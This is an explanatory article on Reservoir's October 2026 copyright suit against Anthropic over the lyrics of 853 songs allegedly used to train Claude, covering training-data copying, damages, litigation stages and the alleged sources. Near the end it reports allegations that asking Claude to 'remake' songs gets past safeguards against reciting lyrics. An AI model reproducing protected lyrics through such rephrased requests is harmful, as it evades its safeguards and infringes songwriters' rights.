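# Reservoir v. Anthropic: the October 2026 lawsuit over song lyrics used to train Claude

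## Song copyright, training data and the law the case rests on

On 21 October 2026 the music publisher Reservoir and two British affiliates sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that Anthropic copied the lyrics of 853 songs without permission to train Claude. *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026), from the AI copyright case tracker PayAuthors, lists three counts. The first is ordinary copyright infringement, and the other two fall under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). One of these is circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that controls access to a work. The other is removal of copyright management information (CMI), such as the title, author's name and copyright notice that accompany a work. Reservoir filed a separate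 suit against the music generator Suno in the same court on the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). Anthropic disagrees with the allegations and intends to fight the suit, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *音乐出版商Reservoir起诉Suno和Anthropic，指控AI训练侵犯歌曲版权* (2026).

### Songs, recordings and publishers

A song on a record usually carries two copyrights. One covers the musical composition, meaning the words and music as written. The other covers the sound recording, meaning a particular performance of that composition. Judy Collins had a hit with "Both Sides Now" in 1968, and Joni Mitchell, who wrote it, released her own version the following year. Those are two recordings of one composition. Record labels typically hold the recording copyrights. Music Business Worldwide noted that the composition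 "Both Sides Now" is in Reservoir's catalogue. Reservoir is suing Anthropic only over compositions, and specifically over their lyrics.

The copyright on a composition covers its lyrics, because the Copyright Act protects "musical works, including any accompanying words". Someone who types out a whole lyric without the melody has still copied a large part of the protected work. Copyright does not cover a song's title or theme, so anyone may write that "Both Sides Now" is about clouds, love and life.

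Songwriters often sign over the copyright in their compositions, or the right to administer it, to a music publisher. The publisher registers the songs, licenses them, collects the money, keeps a share and pays the rest to the writers. Record labels, film producers and streaming services need these licences, as do lyrics services such as Musixmatch and LyricFind, which pay to display the words.

Control over a song also determines who can sue over it. Section 501 of the Copyright Act, as reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, gives that right to the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right", so a company that only had permission to use a song could not bring the case. This is why publishers say in their complaints that they own or exclusively control the songs at issue.

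### How training copies text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers start with random weights and adjust them using an enormous body of text, called the training data. They copy that text at several points during this process.

A developer first collects training text, either by running a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, or by downloading a collection that somebody else has put together. Either way, the developer ends up with a literal copy of a page of lyrics on its disks.

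A raw web page contains menus, advertisements and code as well as its main text. Extraction software keeps what looks like the main text and discards the rest, and other programs remove duplicates and junk. Saving the result to a new file creates a second copy. Extraction can remove the songwriter's name and the copyright notice along with the menus, and Reservoir's copyright management information (CMI) count concerns this kind of removal.

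Next, software splits the cleaned text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. Anyone who has the table that matches numbers to tokens can turn the numbers back into the lyric, so the tokenised version is a third copy, written as numbers.

Training begins only after this, when the computer loads the tokens in batches. Given the first five words of a chorus, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the word the songwriter wrote and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely next time. It repeats this process across all the training data.

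Anthropic has used roughly this process with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an earlier suit by authors, the evidence was that the company selected texts from a central library, then copied, cleaned and tokenised them, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The summary adds that each model retained "compressed copies" of the works it had trained on. A model's weights don't contain a readable file of lyrics, but models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training data nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes the weights themselves a copy.

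A publisher's claim does not depend on the answer to that question. The files made when collecting, cleaning and tokenising the data are ordinary copies, and a developer needs a licence or a legal defence for them even if its model never gives a user a line of a song. Reproducing lyrics in the model's output, the text it writes in reply to a user, is a further act of copying with its own evidence. The publishers who sued Anthropic in 2023 alleged both kinds of copying. Knowing Machines' *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* lists the three points at which they alleged infringement: the first intake of data, the fine-tuning (a later round of training that adjusts how the model responds), and the near-identical lyrics in Claude's answers.

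### Infringement and the fair use defence

Copyright gives its owner several exclusive rights, and the most important one in this case is the right to reproduce the work. To prove infringement, a plaintiff must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. It doesn't have to show that the defendant knew the copying was unlawful, though the court considers that knowledge when it sets damages.

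Under section 411, reproduced in OpenJurist's *17 USC 411*, an owner can sue over a "United States work" only after registering the copyright, or after applying in proper form and being refused. Two of the three plaintiffs in Reservoir's suit are British companies, but that does not exempt their songs. Whether a published song is a United States work depends mainly on where it was first published, and not at all on its present owner's nationality.

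Section 507 also gives a copyright owner three years to sue after a claim accrues. Federal courts in California generally count from when the owner knew, or should have known, of the infringement, and each new act of copying has its own three-year period. Reservoir filed three years and three days after Universal, Concord and other publishers first sued Anthropic over lyrics. Anthropic could therefore argue that claims about its oldest models came too late, though that argument would help little with claims about models it trained later.

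The larger defence is fair use. Section 107, in the official text on GovInfo, the US government's site for statutes and other public documents, permits some unlicensed copying "for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching", scholarship or research. Those are examples, and a commercial use can also qualify. Judges decide case by case, as the copyright guide from Georgetown University Library explains, by weighing four factors:

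1. The purpose and character of the use: judges ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or character and does not merely stand in for the original.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work: creative writing, lyrics included, gets stronger protection than factual writing.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used: copying a whole work counts against the copier, unless the purpose reasonably required it.
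4. The effect on the potential market for the work or on its value: the copier is in trouble if the use takes sales or licence fees that the owner could otherwise have expected.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than tallying them, so a defendant can lose on one and still win. The defendant must prove fair use. A judge may also split the defendant's conduct into separate uses and weigh the factors afresh for each, as the judge in *Bartz* did with training and keeping a permanent library. Anthropic has already argued fair use for song lyrics. In April 2026 it asked the judge in the earlier publishers' case to rule that training Claude was transformative, and compared the process to the way people learn from reading (Konnath, 2026, *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*).

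### What a winning plaintiff can collect

A copyright owner who wins can ask for its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement. Those losses are hard to prove when no one ever agreed on a price, so Congress lets the owner ask instead for statutory damages, which fall within fixed ranges and require no proof of loss. Section 504, printed by the U.S. Copyright Office, sets the ranges for infringement. Section 1203, in the official text on GovInfo, sets them for the two DMCA counts.

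| Violation | Unit of counting | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Each work | $750 ($200 if innocent) | $30,000 ($150,000 if wilful) |
| Circumvention (section 1201) | Each act of circumvention | $200 | $2,500 |
| Removal of CMI (section 1202) | Each violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Total statutory damages depend on the number of awards as well as their size. For infringement, an owner gets one award per work, however often the defendant copied it. A lyric copied from forty web pages and used to train five models would still bring only one award. All the parts of a compilation also count as one work, which gives defendants a reason to argue that songs from one collection should count together. The DMCA sets awards per act or per violation, so a plaintiff who proved several for one song might claim several awards.

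If the court awarded all three sums together, as Reservoir pleads them against Suno, one song with one act of circumvention and one removal of CMI could bring between $3,450 and $177,500. The minimum assumes no finding of innocence, and the maximum falls to $57,500 without wilfulness. At the minimum amounts, the CMI claim is worth more than the infringement claim, which helps explain why publishers plead it.

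The copyright owner must prove wilfulness, which broadly means that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. A defendant who reasonably believed that its copying was fair use can raise that belief as a defence to wilfulness. An infringer who claims innocence must prove that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing. On the DMCA counts, a court that accepts such a claim may reduce the award to zero.

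Under section 412, also on GovInfo, an owner generally cannot recover statutory damages or attorney's fees for infringement that began before the work was registered, unless it was registered within three months of first publication. This rule should seldom affect the publisher of a 1960s hit, but registration dates could matter a good deal for recent songs.

Besides awarding money, a court can issue an injunction against further infringement, impound copies while the case is pending, and order infringing copies destroyed as part of a final judgment.

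### The stages of a federal civil case

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts it alleges, the laws it says the defendant broke and the remedies it wants. Nobody has tested these claims yet. Plaintiffs typically plead facts about themselves from personal knowledge and everything else "on information and belief", which means they believe a statement and have some grounds for it but do not know it first-hand. The lawyer who signs the complaint vouches that such statements have supporting evidence, or are likely to have it once the other side hands over its documents.

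Much of Reservoir's case is alleged on information and belief, including, according to PayAuthors, its claims about how the lyrics reached Claude's training data. Reservoir has little alternative, since a publisher cannot see Anthropic's servers. Federal courts accept such allegations when the defendant holds the facts, provided the complaint has enough detail to make the claim plausible. They are still weaker than Reservoir's statements about which songs it owns.

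The defendant has 21 days after formal delivery of the complaint to respond, or about 60 if it waives formal delivery, and the parties often agree on longer. It can file an answer, admitting or denying each allegation, or a motion to dismiss, arguing that the alleged facts would not break the law even if true. The judge decides that motion by assuming the facts are true, without looking at evidence. If the judge dismisses a count, the plaintiff can often rewrite it and try again, so an early dismissal may settle little. A judge who lets a count proceed has decided only that it is plausible.

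Surviving counts go to discovery, in which each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. This is a publisher's first chance to examine the training data and find evidence for allegations it made on information and belief. Allegations that remain unsupported after discovery fail.

After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on issues where no material fact is in dispute. Courts have often decided fair use at this stage, because the parties may agree on what the defendant did and disagree only about whether it was legal. The ruling can be partial. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge in *Bartz* granted Anthropic summary judgment on training and on books it had bought and scanned, denied it on pirated copies in Anthropic's library, and left the damages for those copies to a trial.

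At trial, a jury usually decides the disputed facts. Section 504 sets statutory damages at the amount "the court considers just", but the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) that either party may insist that a jury decide the amount. Jurors can therefore end up choosing a figure between $750 and $150,000 a song. The losing side can appeal, which in California means going to the Ninth Circuit, and the parties can settle at any point before the case ends.

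## Who is suing, over which songs, and for how much

All three plaintiffs belong to one corporate group. The lead plaintiff, Reservoir Media Management, Inc., is a Delaware corporation headquartered in New York. It owns Reservoir Media Management (UK) Limited, which owns Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. Limited, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reservoir sues Suno for $157.5m over 1,050 songs in AI training data*. Rijo was describing the complaint against Suno, but the same companies are suing Anthropic.

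Shapiro, Bernstein began as a New York sheet-music publisher around 1900, and its name now belongs to a British company two levels below Reservoir in the corporate structure. Music groups often hold their copyrights in several companies like this. All three companies are probably in the case because only the owner of a right can sue over it, so leaving one out would have given Anthropic an easy way to get the claims over that company's songs dismissed.

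The parent company, Reservoir Media, Inc., is not a plaintiff. It trades on Nasdaq as RSVR, and in a press release on the day of the suits it called itself "an award-winning independent music company" (Reservoir Media, 2026). "Independent" means it is not part of the three majors, Universal, Sony and Warner. According to the Suno complaint, quoted by Rijo, the company's catalogue holds "tens of thousands of musical compositions and master recordings".

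*Reservoir Media steigert Umsatz um vier Prozent* (Schwenger, 2026) reports that Reservoir had revenue of $49.9 million and a net profit of $4.6 million in the three months to 30 September 2026. Reservoir grows partly by buying catalogues, and in that quarter it acquired rights to the songs of José Feliciano and the jazz composer Billy Strayhorn.

Purchases like these can complicate a lawsuit because Section 501 of the Copyright Act lets an owner sue over infringement that happened while it held the right. A publisher that bought a song in 2026 can therefore sue over copying in 2022 only if the seller transferred its old claims along with the song. Sale contracts often include those claims, but Anthropic can ask to see the contracts.

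Richard S. Busch of the Nashville firm Adams & Reese signed the Suno complaint, alongside the San Francisco firm Skaggs Faucette. The same lawyers probably wrote the Anthropic complaint too, judging by the two case numbers, which are only three apart, and Busch's earlier involvement in a similar pair of suits. He speaks for Round Hill, another publisher with separate suits against Suno and Anthropic, in Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill sues Suno and Anthropic*.

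### What each side has said

Golnar Khosrowshahi, Reservoir's founder and chief executive, named neither defendant in her statement to Music Business Worldwide. She said that AI companies must not build their technology by exploiting other people's work in breach of creators' rights, and that Reservoir will hold AI platforms legally accountable when it believes they have exploited its writers' work without permission. She added that Reservoir would keep advocating a framework that supports technological progress and protects creative work. Her statement sounds more like a demand for licences than a demand that AI companies stop using songs.

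Anthropic said it disagrees with the allegations and will defend itself vigorously, according to a story from the Chinese business outlet Jiemian News that Sina carried on 23 October. Suno had not commented by then. In the reply as reported, Anthropic neither admitted nor denied training Claude on Reservoir's lyrics. It has argued fair use against the publishers who sued it earlier, and will presumably do so again.

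### The 853 songs

The complaint against Anthropic covers 853 musical compositions that the plaintiffs say they own or exclusively control. These include songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna, according to PayAuthors.

"Songs by" an artist can mean songs the artist wrote or songs the artist only recorded. Mitchell is known for songs she wrote herself, but Cash and Madonna recorded many songs by other people. Reservoir's claim covers the composition, so its right to a Cash song may come from a much less famous songwriter.

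The song titles in Music Business Worldwide's and Rijo's reports come from the complaint against Suno, which has its own list. Many of those songs may well be on the Anthropic list too, since their lyrics are famous and easy to find online, but saying that any particular song is in this suit would be a guess.

The phrase "exclusively control" extends the claim to songs Reservoir does not own, where the writer kept the copyright and gave the publisher the sole right to license the song. That right can be enough for the publisher to sue.

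Co-written songs are harder to sue over. If four people write a hit, each may sign with a different publisher, and each publisher then holds a share. Under US law, any co-owner can generally grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others. If Reservoir held only half of a song, Anthropic could try to find out whether the owner of the other half had licensed it. Reservoir avoids that problem if it sues only over songs it controls completely, and in the Suno complaint it claims to own "100 percent" of the US copyrights or to control them exclusively. Limiting the suit to such songs might also explain why a company with tens of thousands of compositions and recordings is suing over so few, although Reservoir may simply have picked the songs that are easiest to prove.

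Reservoir will have to back up its claim song by song if Anthropic contests it. The contracts behind some of these songs may be decades old, and a gap in the paperwork could defeat Reservoir's claim to a song even if the rest of its case succeeds. Late registration can also rule out statutory damages. According to Rijo, Reservoir states in the Suno complaint that the US Copyright Office has registered every song on that list.

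### The companion suit against Suno

Suno's software generates whole songs, with singing and instruments, from a written prompt. Reservoir accuses Suno of copying audio as well as lyrics. The complaint covers 1,050 compositions and makes the same three kinds of claim as the suit against Anthropic.

Record labels sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024, and in its answer Suno described its training data as "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open Internet". Reservoir cites this description and calls it "a near certainty" that such a broad collection contains its songs. The argument is reasonable, but Reservoir could not make it against Anthropic without a similar admission about lyrics.

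As Rijo points out, Suno said in the same sentence that it gathered this music while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". Reservoir relies on the first half of the sentence to show that Suno has its songs, but rejects the second half, because its circumvention claim requires that Suno got past technical protections.

PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026) describes two ways Suno allegedly did that. One is stream-ripping, saving a permanent copy of audio that a site offers only for streaming. Reservoir alleges that Suno used the free programs YT-DL and YT-DLP to defeat the "rolling cipher" that protects YouTube's media files. The other is scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. Reservoir alleges that Suno used tools from Bright Data, a web data company, to get past logins, paywalls and bot defences on licensed streaming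 and lyrics sites. Some of those tools were proxies, which route requests through other computers to make their source harder to trace.

Some of this comes from Suno source code that a hacker obtained and the technology news site *404 Media* reported on in July 2026. Citing that report, Reservoir alleges that Suno scraped "millions of songs and lyrics" from YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius. According to the complaint, one part of the code saved 2,057,486 artist records from YouTube Music. The records are of artists, not songs, and they do not show which of Reservoir's 1,050 compositions Suno copied.

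Reservoir did not sue Bright Data, but Gerencia 360 Music's *COMPLAINT AND DEMAND FOR JURY TRIAL* (2026), which the same two law firms filed against Suno on 31 August, names two Bright Data companies as defendants. So the lawyers had already sued the supplier in another case and chose not to do so for Reservoir.

Reservoir also argues that Suno, by signing licensing deals with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, has all but admitted that there is "a functioning market" for music as training data. If such a market exists, unlicensed training deprives publishers of fees they could have earned, which would count against Suno on the fourth fair use factor. The argument applies less easily to Anthropic, because a licence for a music generator to train on songs is weak evidence of what a language model developer would pay for lyrics. BMG has a deal with Suno but is suing Anthropic, which shows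 that a publisher can treat the two differently.

Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Reservoir Media verklagt Suno* that Reservoir cites a Californian ruling that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies is not fair use. Schwarzkopp adds that a Munich court reasoned similarly when the German collecting society GEMA sued Suno. German law has no general fair use defence, though, so an American judge would have little reason to follow that court.

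### Why the two lists differ

The Suno list is 197 songs longer than the Anthropic list. The most likely reason, though this is an inference, is that instrumentals have no lyrics for a language model to copy. Reservoir names Miles Davis's "So What" in the Suno complaint, which Davis recorded without words. It also names Glenn Miller and His Orchestra's instrumental recording of "In the Mood", but that tune has lyrics by Andy Razaf, so a song known as an instrumental could still belong on a list of lyrics.

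Instrumentals may not account for the whole gap. Reservoir may also have dropped songs whose lyrics it could not find on the websites or in the datasets it believes Anthropic used. The shorter list may even include songs that are not on the longer one.

### What the claims could be worth

Against Suno, Reservoir asks for its actual losses and Suno's profits or, alternatively, statutory damages. It calculated its statutory totals by multiplying the highest award on each count by 1,050 songs, which assumes one act of circumvention and one removal of CMI per song. The same method gives about $151.4 million for the 853 songs in the Anthropic case. The two Anthropic columns below are calculated from the statutory ranges, not quoted from Reservoir's complaint.

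| Count | Suno, 1,050 works: maximum as pleaded | Anthropic, 853 works: maximum as calculated | Anthropic, 853 works: ordinary minimum as calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement | $157,500,000 | $127,950,000 | $639,750 |
| Circumvention | $2,625,000 | $2,132,500 | $170,600 |
| Removal of CMI | $26,250,000 | $21,325,000 | $2,132,500 |
| Total | $186,375,000 | $151,407,500 | $2,942,850 |

The maximum for Anthropic, about $151 million, is roughly fifty times the minimum, and most of the difference depends on whether the infringement is found to be wilful. Without that finding, the ceiling is $30,000 a song, which lowers the infringement maximum to $25.59 million and the total to about $49 million. The remaining $102 million or so depends on what Anthropic knew or believed when it copied the lyrics.

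Even $49 million would be close to the revenue of Reservoir's parent company in its latest quarter. At the low end, $639,750 for infringement alone might not cover the cost of taking a case like this to trial, although the court can order the losing side to pay legal fees.

Each song that Anthropic gets removed from the list lowers the maximum by $177,500. Anthropic could also invoke the compilation rule for songs from one album or songbook. Reservoir has a good counterargument, because federal courts in California tend to ask whether each work has independent economic value, and publishers license songs one at a time.

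Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $3,000 a book to settle *Bartz*. At that rate, 853 songs would come to $2.56 million, a little below the calculated minimum for all three counts together. But that rate was a settlement price rather than a jury award, and a publisher that expected to prove wilful infringement would have little reason to accept it.

Reservoir could collect from both Suno and Anthropic for the same song, because the rule of one award per work applies to each infringer separately and Reservoir is accusing them of separate acts of copying. The maximum awards against the two companies total about $338 million.

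These totals assume that Reservoir wins on every count for every song. If Anthropic establishes that all of the copying was fair use, there is no infringement award.

### The other orders Reservoir wants

Reservoir is also asking for a permanent injunction, a final court order requiring Anthropic to stop the infringement. 财联社's *Anthropic因训练Claude AI模型使用受版权保护音乐遭起诉* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, lists the injunction alongside statutory damages and other unspecified relief. According to the report, Reservoir alleges that the infringement is continuing, that Claude reproduces songs almost in full in its answers, and that Anthropic has never paid for the lyrics. Reservoir also says this has seriously damaged the value of its licensing business.

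Reservoir would not automatically get an injunction if it won the case. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff in a federal court has had to show, among other things, harm that money cannot adequately repair. This is hard for a music publisher to show, because it sells licences, and money can usually make up for a lost licence fee. Reservoir would do better to argue that the harm goes beyond missing fees. For instance, it could argue that free lyrics from Claude push down the price that every licensed lyrics service pays, by an amount nobody can measure.

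In the Suno case, Reservoir wants the court to impound or destroy unauthorised copies of its songs, including any in Suno's training datasets and model weights. It also wants an accounting that would force Suno to disclose all its training data and scraping.

The demand about weights is the most drastic of these. Engineers can't simply delete a lyric from a model's weights, because training on it changes numbers that the model also uses for other text. They can filter the model's answers or try to remove the influence of particular texts, but the sure way to remove a song's influence is to train a new model without it. If Reservoir sought and won the same order against Anthropic, the cost of complying could far exceed the damages. A judge would have to weigh that cost against the benefit to Reservoir, and might well prefer an order about Claude's output.

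### Where the case stands

Reservoir's suit against Anthropic is case 5:26-cv-12308 in the Northern District of California, and its suit against Suno is case 3:26-cv-12305. The first digit indicates the courthouse, 5 for San Jose and 3 for San Francisco, but is only a weak clue to where a case will end up. For example, BMG's *COMPLAINT AND DEMAND FOR JURY TRIAL* (2026), filed against Anthropic on 17 March, has a San Jose number in its caption and a San Francisco number in the court's filing stamp.

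PayAuthors reports that Reservoir names the Concord and BMG suits against Anthropic as related cases. Under the court's local rules, cases are related when they concern substantially the same parties, property or events, and when separate judges would probably duplicate work or reach conflicting results. The judge with the earliest case decides whether they are related, and if she agrees that they are, the newer case normally moves to her.

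That judge would probably be Eumi Lee, who presides over the first Concord suit. In October 2025 she refused to dismiss several of the publishers' claims in that suit, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets Music Publishers' Copyright Lawsuit Against AI Firm Anthropic Move Forward* (2025). PayAuthors' entry on Reservoir's suit doesn't name a judge. Relating the cases would not merge them, and Reservoir would still have to prove its claims about its own songs. But Lee would already know the technology and the arguments, and her view of fair use in the Concord suit would be a strong guide to her view in Reservoir's.

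Reservoir sued on 21 October, and Anthropic had not responded in court by the next day, when PayAuthors published its entry. If Reservoir formally delivered the complaint on the day it filed, Anthropic's response would be due by 12 November. If Reservoir instead asked Anthropic that day to waive formal delivery, and Anthropic agreed, the response would be due on 21 December. An agreed extension could delay the first full account of Anthropic's defence until 2027.

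## How the complaint says the lyrics reached Claude

In its complaint, Reservoir names the text collections from which it believes Claude learned the lyrics. PayAuthors lists them as web crawls such as Common Crawl, the book collection Books3, a larger dataset called The Pile and its subset of YouTube captions, and the Internet Archive. Reservoir also cites Anthropic's downloads of books from pirate libraries, which came to light in *Bartz*. According to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*, Reservoir alleges that Anthropic pirated songs from the internet and removed their copyright management information (CMI).

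To prove copying from a collection it names, Reservoir has to show that the collection contains lyrics, that Anthropic used it, and that a given Reservoir song was in the part Anthropic used. Outsiders can check what the public collections contain, and Anthropic has disclosed some of its early sources. For now, the claim that any one of the 853 songs was used to train a particular Claude model is mostly an inference.

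### Common Crawl

Common Crawl is an American non-profit that saves copies of web pages and gives them away. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes Common Crawl's archive as website crawls from 2008 onwards, containing raw pages, metadata and extracted text. The crawler can save any lyrics page that the public can open, unless the site tells crawlers to stay out.

Reservoir alleges that the crawls took its lyrics from licensed lyrics sites. A site's licence to display a song does not pass to someone who saves the page. According to Fortune (2026), Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, which are also suing Anthropic, say that scraping Musixmatch breaks its user agreement and that LyricFind's privacy policy restricts reproduction. Breaking a website's terms is not in itself copyright infringement, but such terms make it harder to argue that anyone had agreed to the copying.

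Common Crawl contains lyrics. It publishes an index of the web addresses in each crawl, so Reservoir can look up a lyrics page and see whether and when the crawler saved it.

Anthropic has also documented its use of Common Crawl, at least for its early models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data for a series of Anthropic research models with up to 52 billion parameters. Of the natural-language text, 55% was "heavily filtered" Common Crawl data (about 220 billion tokens), 32% was "internet books" (128 billion tokens), and the rest came from smaller sets.

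Those models predate the first public release of Claude. Anthropic has since disclosed less about its training data. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a technical report released with the model, it described a proprietary mix of data that included publicly available information from the internet. It also said its own crawler follows sites' instructions to stay out and does not enter pages that require a login. This description leaves open whether the mix included Common Crawl.

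### The Pile and its YouTube captions

The Pile is an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that the volunteer research group EleutherAI built for training language models. It combines 22 smaller datasets, including scientific papers, court opinions, computer code, web pages and books. Lyrics could have entered through several of them, and Reservoir singles out the dataset of YouTube captions.

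To build that subset, the team used a language model to help write a long list of search terms. They collected up to 1,000 videos for each term and downloaded the captions people had written, excluding those YouTube generates automatically. The data would include a song's lyrics if someone had captioned its video.

The team gathered captions for 173,651 videos this way. Their search terms focused mainly on educational topics, and the captions make up only 0.6% of The Pile as weighted for training. The captions probably include some songs, but they are unlikely to include a large share of Reservoir's list.

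Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported taking most of their smaller datasets from The Pile, but did not mention the YouTube captions by name. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokeswoman confirmed to the news site Proof News that the company had used The Pile for Claude, and said YouTube subtitles were a very small part of it. Her statement is good evidence that Anthropic had the captions, but it doesn't show which Claude models were trained on them.

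### Books3

Books3 is the largest book collection in The Pile, and it also circulated separately. The programmer Shawn Presser had made available a copy of Bibliotik, a members-only file-sharing site, and Gao and colleagues took Books3 from that copy. It holds about 196,600 books, based on the total size and average length they report. They acknowledged that the host was not authorised by the owners to post the books.

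Lyrics appear in collections of songwriters' lyrics, in biographies and memoirs, and in novels that quote a verse. Songbooks would be a less reliable source, because electronic books often store sheet music as images, which a plain-text copy leaves out. Reservoir could search a copy of Books3 for each of its songs, but a few quoted lines would support a claim less strongly than a complete lyric.

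In *Bartz*, the judge found that an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3 in early 2021. Even if Anthropic used all of Books3, most of the "internet books" in the 2021 paper came from somewhere else. Books3 is about 27 billion tokens by Gao and colleagues' measurements, and the 2021 paper reports 128 billion tokens of internet books, without repeating any text.

As part of the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic certified that it trained no commercially released model on the files it torrented from two other pirate libraries, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. The certification does not establish what Anthropic did with Books3.

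### The Internet Archive

The Internet Archive is a non-profit digital library. Its Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, including lyrics sites that have since changed or closed. The Archive also holds scanned books and old recordings, so lyrics could come from a saved web page, a songbook or a scanned record sleeve.

The Archive is the weakest of the routes Reservoir alleges. It contains lyrics, but little in the public record ties it to Claude. Askell and colleagues do not name it in their account of Anthropic's training data. Other publishers suing Anthropic have focused on other collections. In *Concord II*, filed in January 2026, they named The Pile, Books3, the YouTube captions and Common Crawl, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Reservoir may have information about the Archive that those publishers lacked, or it may be naming every large public source it can.

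### From a collection to a particular song

A song can be in Common Crawl and still be missing from a dataset made from it. For example, to build the Pile's Common Crawl extract, Gao and colleagues divided the archive's files from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks and processed 22 of them, chosen at random. They then filtered the pages for quality, keeping about 24%.

If Common Crawl had saved 100 pages with the words of one song, the chance that at least one of them reached those 22 chunks would be about 45%. The chance that at least one also passed the quality filter would be about 13%, assuming lyrics pages passed at the average rate. Removing duplicates usually leaves one copy. A hit that appears on thousands of saved pages would very likely get through, but an obscure album track might not.

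Anthropic's early selection of Common Crawl text, at 220 billion tokens, was about four times the size of The Pile's extract, so it must have drawn on the archive more widely. That makes it more likely to have included Reservoir's lyrics, but "heavily filtered" doesn't specify what was removed. A filter that favours encyclopaedia-style prose might throw out lyrics because their lines are short and repetitive.

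How the lyrics reached Claude may also differ from one model to the next. The *Concord II* publishers allege that Anthropic trains each new model from scratch on newly copied data. If so, proof that a song was in the 2021 data would be weak evidence that it was used to train a model released in 2026. This is a problem for Reservoir because the best public evidence of Anthropic's sources concerns its oldest models, and claims about those models are the most likely to have been filed too late.

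Discovery could settle most of this, because Anthropic's engineers or an expert for Reservoir could search the stored training data for a distinctive line from each song. A match would show that the song was in the data, however it got there. If Anthropic didn't keep a copy of an old dataset, Reservoir would have to rely on records of how the company built it.

How the lyrics reached Claude would still matter for the two DMCA counts, because copying a song from a circulating file of books raises different questions about access controls and credits than copying it from a lyrics site.

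### How software separates a lyric from its credits

Reservoir alleges that Anthropic's extraction tools stripped out the CMI. Such tools read a page's underlying code, which divides the page into blocks such as headings, paragraphs, menus and footers. They typically score each block by its length, its position and how much of it consists of links. A long block with few links looks like the main text, while a short line at the bottom of the page looks like boilerplate, the standard material a site repeats on every page.

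Here is how that might work on an invented lyrics page:

| Part of the page | Text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Home, Artists, Top 100, Sign in | Tool drops it |
| Heading | Paper Lanterns | Depends on the tool |
| Credit | Written by Dana Wells | Depends on the tool |
| Main text | The lanterns lean along the river wall / The tide has learned their names by heart | Tool keeps it |
| Related links | More songs by Dana Wells | Tool drops it |
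| Footer | © 2004 Harbour Lane Music. All rights reserved. | Tool drops it |

The output would be the two lines of the song, perhaps with its title. A person reading that file would not know who wrote or owned the song.

Common Crawl offers its own extracted text as well as the raw pages. Gao and colleagues found that this text often still contained menus and footers, so a developer who used it unchanged would probably keep more copyright notices, along with a lot of junk.

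In *Concord I*, other publishers make a more specific allegation, that Anthropic's co-founders compared two extraction programs, Newspaper and jusText, on a page with footnotes, a copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice. The publishers say jusText left all three in place and Newspaper removed them, which was considered "a significant improvement". Judge Eumi Lee recounts this in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), but a ruling on a motion to dismiss does not prove the allegation. Round Hill names a third program, Readability, and alleges that Anthropic regarded ownership details as "useless junk", according to Music Business Worldwide.

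Developers can have ordinary reasons for preferring one tool over another. Gao and colleagues looked at the output of several programs and chose jusText for The Pile's Common Crawl extract. They used Newspaper for another web dataset, partly to match an earlier version and partly to avoid depending on the quirks of a single tool.

They also noticed that jusText discarded more text than many of the alternatives. This seems at odds with the publishers' account, in which jusText was the tool that kept too much. Both could be true, since a program can discard more text overall and still keep the footer on one test page. But the discrepancy suggests that a single test is weak evidence of how the two tools treated copyright notices in general.

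EleutherAI had already run the web pages in The Pile through these extraction programs, and its captions files contained each video's subtitles but not its description, where credits often appear. Any credits missing from those files were gone before Anthropic downloaded them. Reservoir's allegation about Anthropic's own tools therefore fits best with raw web pages that Anthropic processed itself.

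### What Claude's answers can prove

Reservoir also alleges that a recent Claude model still reproduces songs when asked to remake them. Such a request doesn't ask for the lyrics directly, so it may get past safeguards designed to stop Claude from reciting a song.

Round Hill makes a similar allegation. According to Music Business Worldwide, the company says it asked Claude to rewrite three of its songs "for a modern audience", and it quotes a remark by Claude about how close the new versions kept coming to the originals. The remark is weak evidence of what Claude trained on, because models can be wrong about their own workings. The rewritten lyrics are much better evidence, since anyone can compare them with the originals.

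A model is unlikely to reproduce a long stretch of a lyric exactly by luck. If it gave the correct next token a 50% chance at every step, it would get 100 tokens in a row right about once in 10^30 attempts. If it gave each correct token a 99% chance, it would succeed more than a third of the time. A model normally becomes that confident about unusual wording because it has seen the passage in training, often many times. Famous lyrics are good candidates for memorisation because many websites carry them.

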